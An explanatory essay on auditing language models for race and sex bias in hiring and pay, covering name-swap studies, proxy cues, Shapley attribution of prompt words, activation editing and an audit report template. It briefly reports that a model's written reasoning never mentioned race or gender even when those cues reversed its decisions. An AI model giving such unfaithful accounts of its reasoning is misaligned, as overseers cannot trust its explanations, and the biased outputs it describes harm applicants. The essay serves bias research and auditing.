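In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose to interview candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. The direction changed between versions, and the newest model tested dates from April 2026, so an employer would need to test the version it uses.

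Results also depend on the task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A model could therefore pass a test of interview decisions and still recommend lower pay for women.

Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that asking for ratings instead of rankings had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

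Names are also imperfect stand-ins for race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely points to a single attribute. A gap between a model's outputs for two names could reflect the class or education level it associates with each name.

A name swap also leaves every other cue in place. In the salary study, the male and female résumés differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. They described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues varied the two sets of cues separately on 300 résumés, the wording affected salaries in all eight combinations of model and instructions, while the male name, title and pronouns raised salaries in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap.

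Removing candidates' names doesn't stop a model from responding to race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, replaced the names with an alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. *PopResume* (2026) estimated the effects of race on résumé scores for software developers. For one Llama model, the direct effect was 0.55 and the indirect effect was −0.96, for a total of −0.41. Measuring only the direct effect would have given the wrong sign for the overall difference.

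### Shapley values for words

Several recent methods treat the words or sections of a prompt as players and give each a Shapley value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) calculates $v(S)$ by deleting everything outside $S$ and running the model on what remains.

Marginal Shapley values give zero to any feature the model ignores, but this guarantee can fail when a word is deleted instead of replaced with another value. Suppose a model gives a résumé 0.7 whatever name is on it, 0.5 if the name is deleted, and 0.1 if the prompt is empty or contains only the name. The name adds nothing if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The model treats every name alike, but the name is not a null player because deleting it from the résumé lowers the score.

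The auditor can restore the guarantee by replacing the applicant's name with names from a reference list. The score then stays at 0.7, and the name gets exactly zero credit. This applies the marginal version to text. Comparing the credit for different names on the same résumé also helps, since without the replacement every name in this example gets the same 0.1.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a word may also appear to change the output when it has no effect. Naudot and colleagues prove that the null player axiom still holds for the measured outputs, but when these are random, few words will be null players. Storing one answer for each set of words makes the credits add up correctly but doesn't remove the noise, because the answers with and without a word still come from separate runs. Averaging many runs reduces the error.

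This makes it hard to interpret the finding in Mohammadi's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) that seemingly uninformative parts of a prompt can disproportionately influence decisions. The model may really be sensitive to those parts, or it may be reacting to incomplete prompts.

The auditor also has to choose what to measure and which words can be removed. Naudot and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each output was to the output for the full prompt. A name could change the phrasing of an answer without changing the decision, so a hiring audit would do better to measure the probability of an interview. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, keeps the answer instructions in every set. A hiring audit could likewise keep the job description and instructions fixed and delete only parts of the résumé.

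Even with good choices, several cues can share the credit. If a model deducts 0.2 whenever either the name or the college suggests that an applicant is Black, each cue gets −0.1 on a résumé that contains both. Swapping only the name doesn't change the score, because the college still triggers the deduction. As with career breaks and part-time work, the auditor has to change both together.

### Looking inside the model

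For models whose internal calculations are accessible, an auditor can try to remove the information about race itself. Karvonen and Marks recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for texts about Black and White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $u$. They then changed each activation $h$ to

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the groups along that direction. The edited activation no longer indicates either race along $u$.

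The researchers tested this on résumés with a realistic description of the employer, because instructions not to discriminate had worked well only on simpler prompts. Adding the description raised one Mistral model's gap in favour of Black candidates from 2% to 11%. After editing for race and gender, all the gaps were below 2.5%. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts.

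This is fairly strong evidence of proxy use, as Datta and colleagues define it, because an internal quantity associated with race influenced the decision. It is not conclusive, because the direction may also carry other information, such as the college's prestige or location.

Reading a model's stated reasons is a poor substitute for testing whether its decision changes when the demographic cue does. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing that cue reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

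Failing to find an internal feature for race is also weak evidence that a model ignores it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) showed that changing activations related to race affected a model's mortgage decisions, yet sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate activations into meaningful features, produced none for race. The information may be spread across many features, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also describes it as distributed. Even when researchers find race features, removing them may not eliminate bias. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that this reduced bias in simple clinical tasks but was less successful in realistic ones.

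### What an audit report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which covers the model and output, the features, the reference data, the value function, and the calculation method and its known weaknesses. Their example for a credit model is short enough to be practical. It lists the interventional version of TreeSHAP, 1,000 reference rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, but not whether any of the 14 columns records a prohibited attribute or could be a proxy for one. A discrimination audit needs that information and the source of the group labels.

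For the moving company, the report could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The deployed version. Score out of 100 for attributions, hiring decision for group comparisons |
| Value function | Marginal to test for direct use, conditional to look for features related to sex |
| Reference data | All 200 applicants. Columns shuffled separately for the first marginal test only |
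| Features included | Sex, lifting ability, career break, part-time work. The last two combined when comparing marginal and conditional values |
| Treatment of dependence | Conditional averages from exact matches. Career breaks and part-time work always occur together, and 83% of applicants with both are women |
| Source of group labels | Sex as applicants reported it |
| Calculation | Exact, over every set of features, with no limit on how many receive a score |
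| Gaps in the data | No applicant had worked part-time without a career break |

For each finding, the auditor should also state the kind of reliance it supports and the people it affects, because "the model relies on sex" would be too vague. Here, the auditor could write that the model uses sex directly for applicants who worked part-time without a career break, but that none of the 200 applicants had such a record. The auditor could add that the model's use of work history accounts for 14 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between men's and women's hiring rates.
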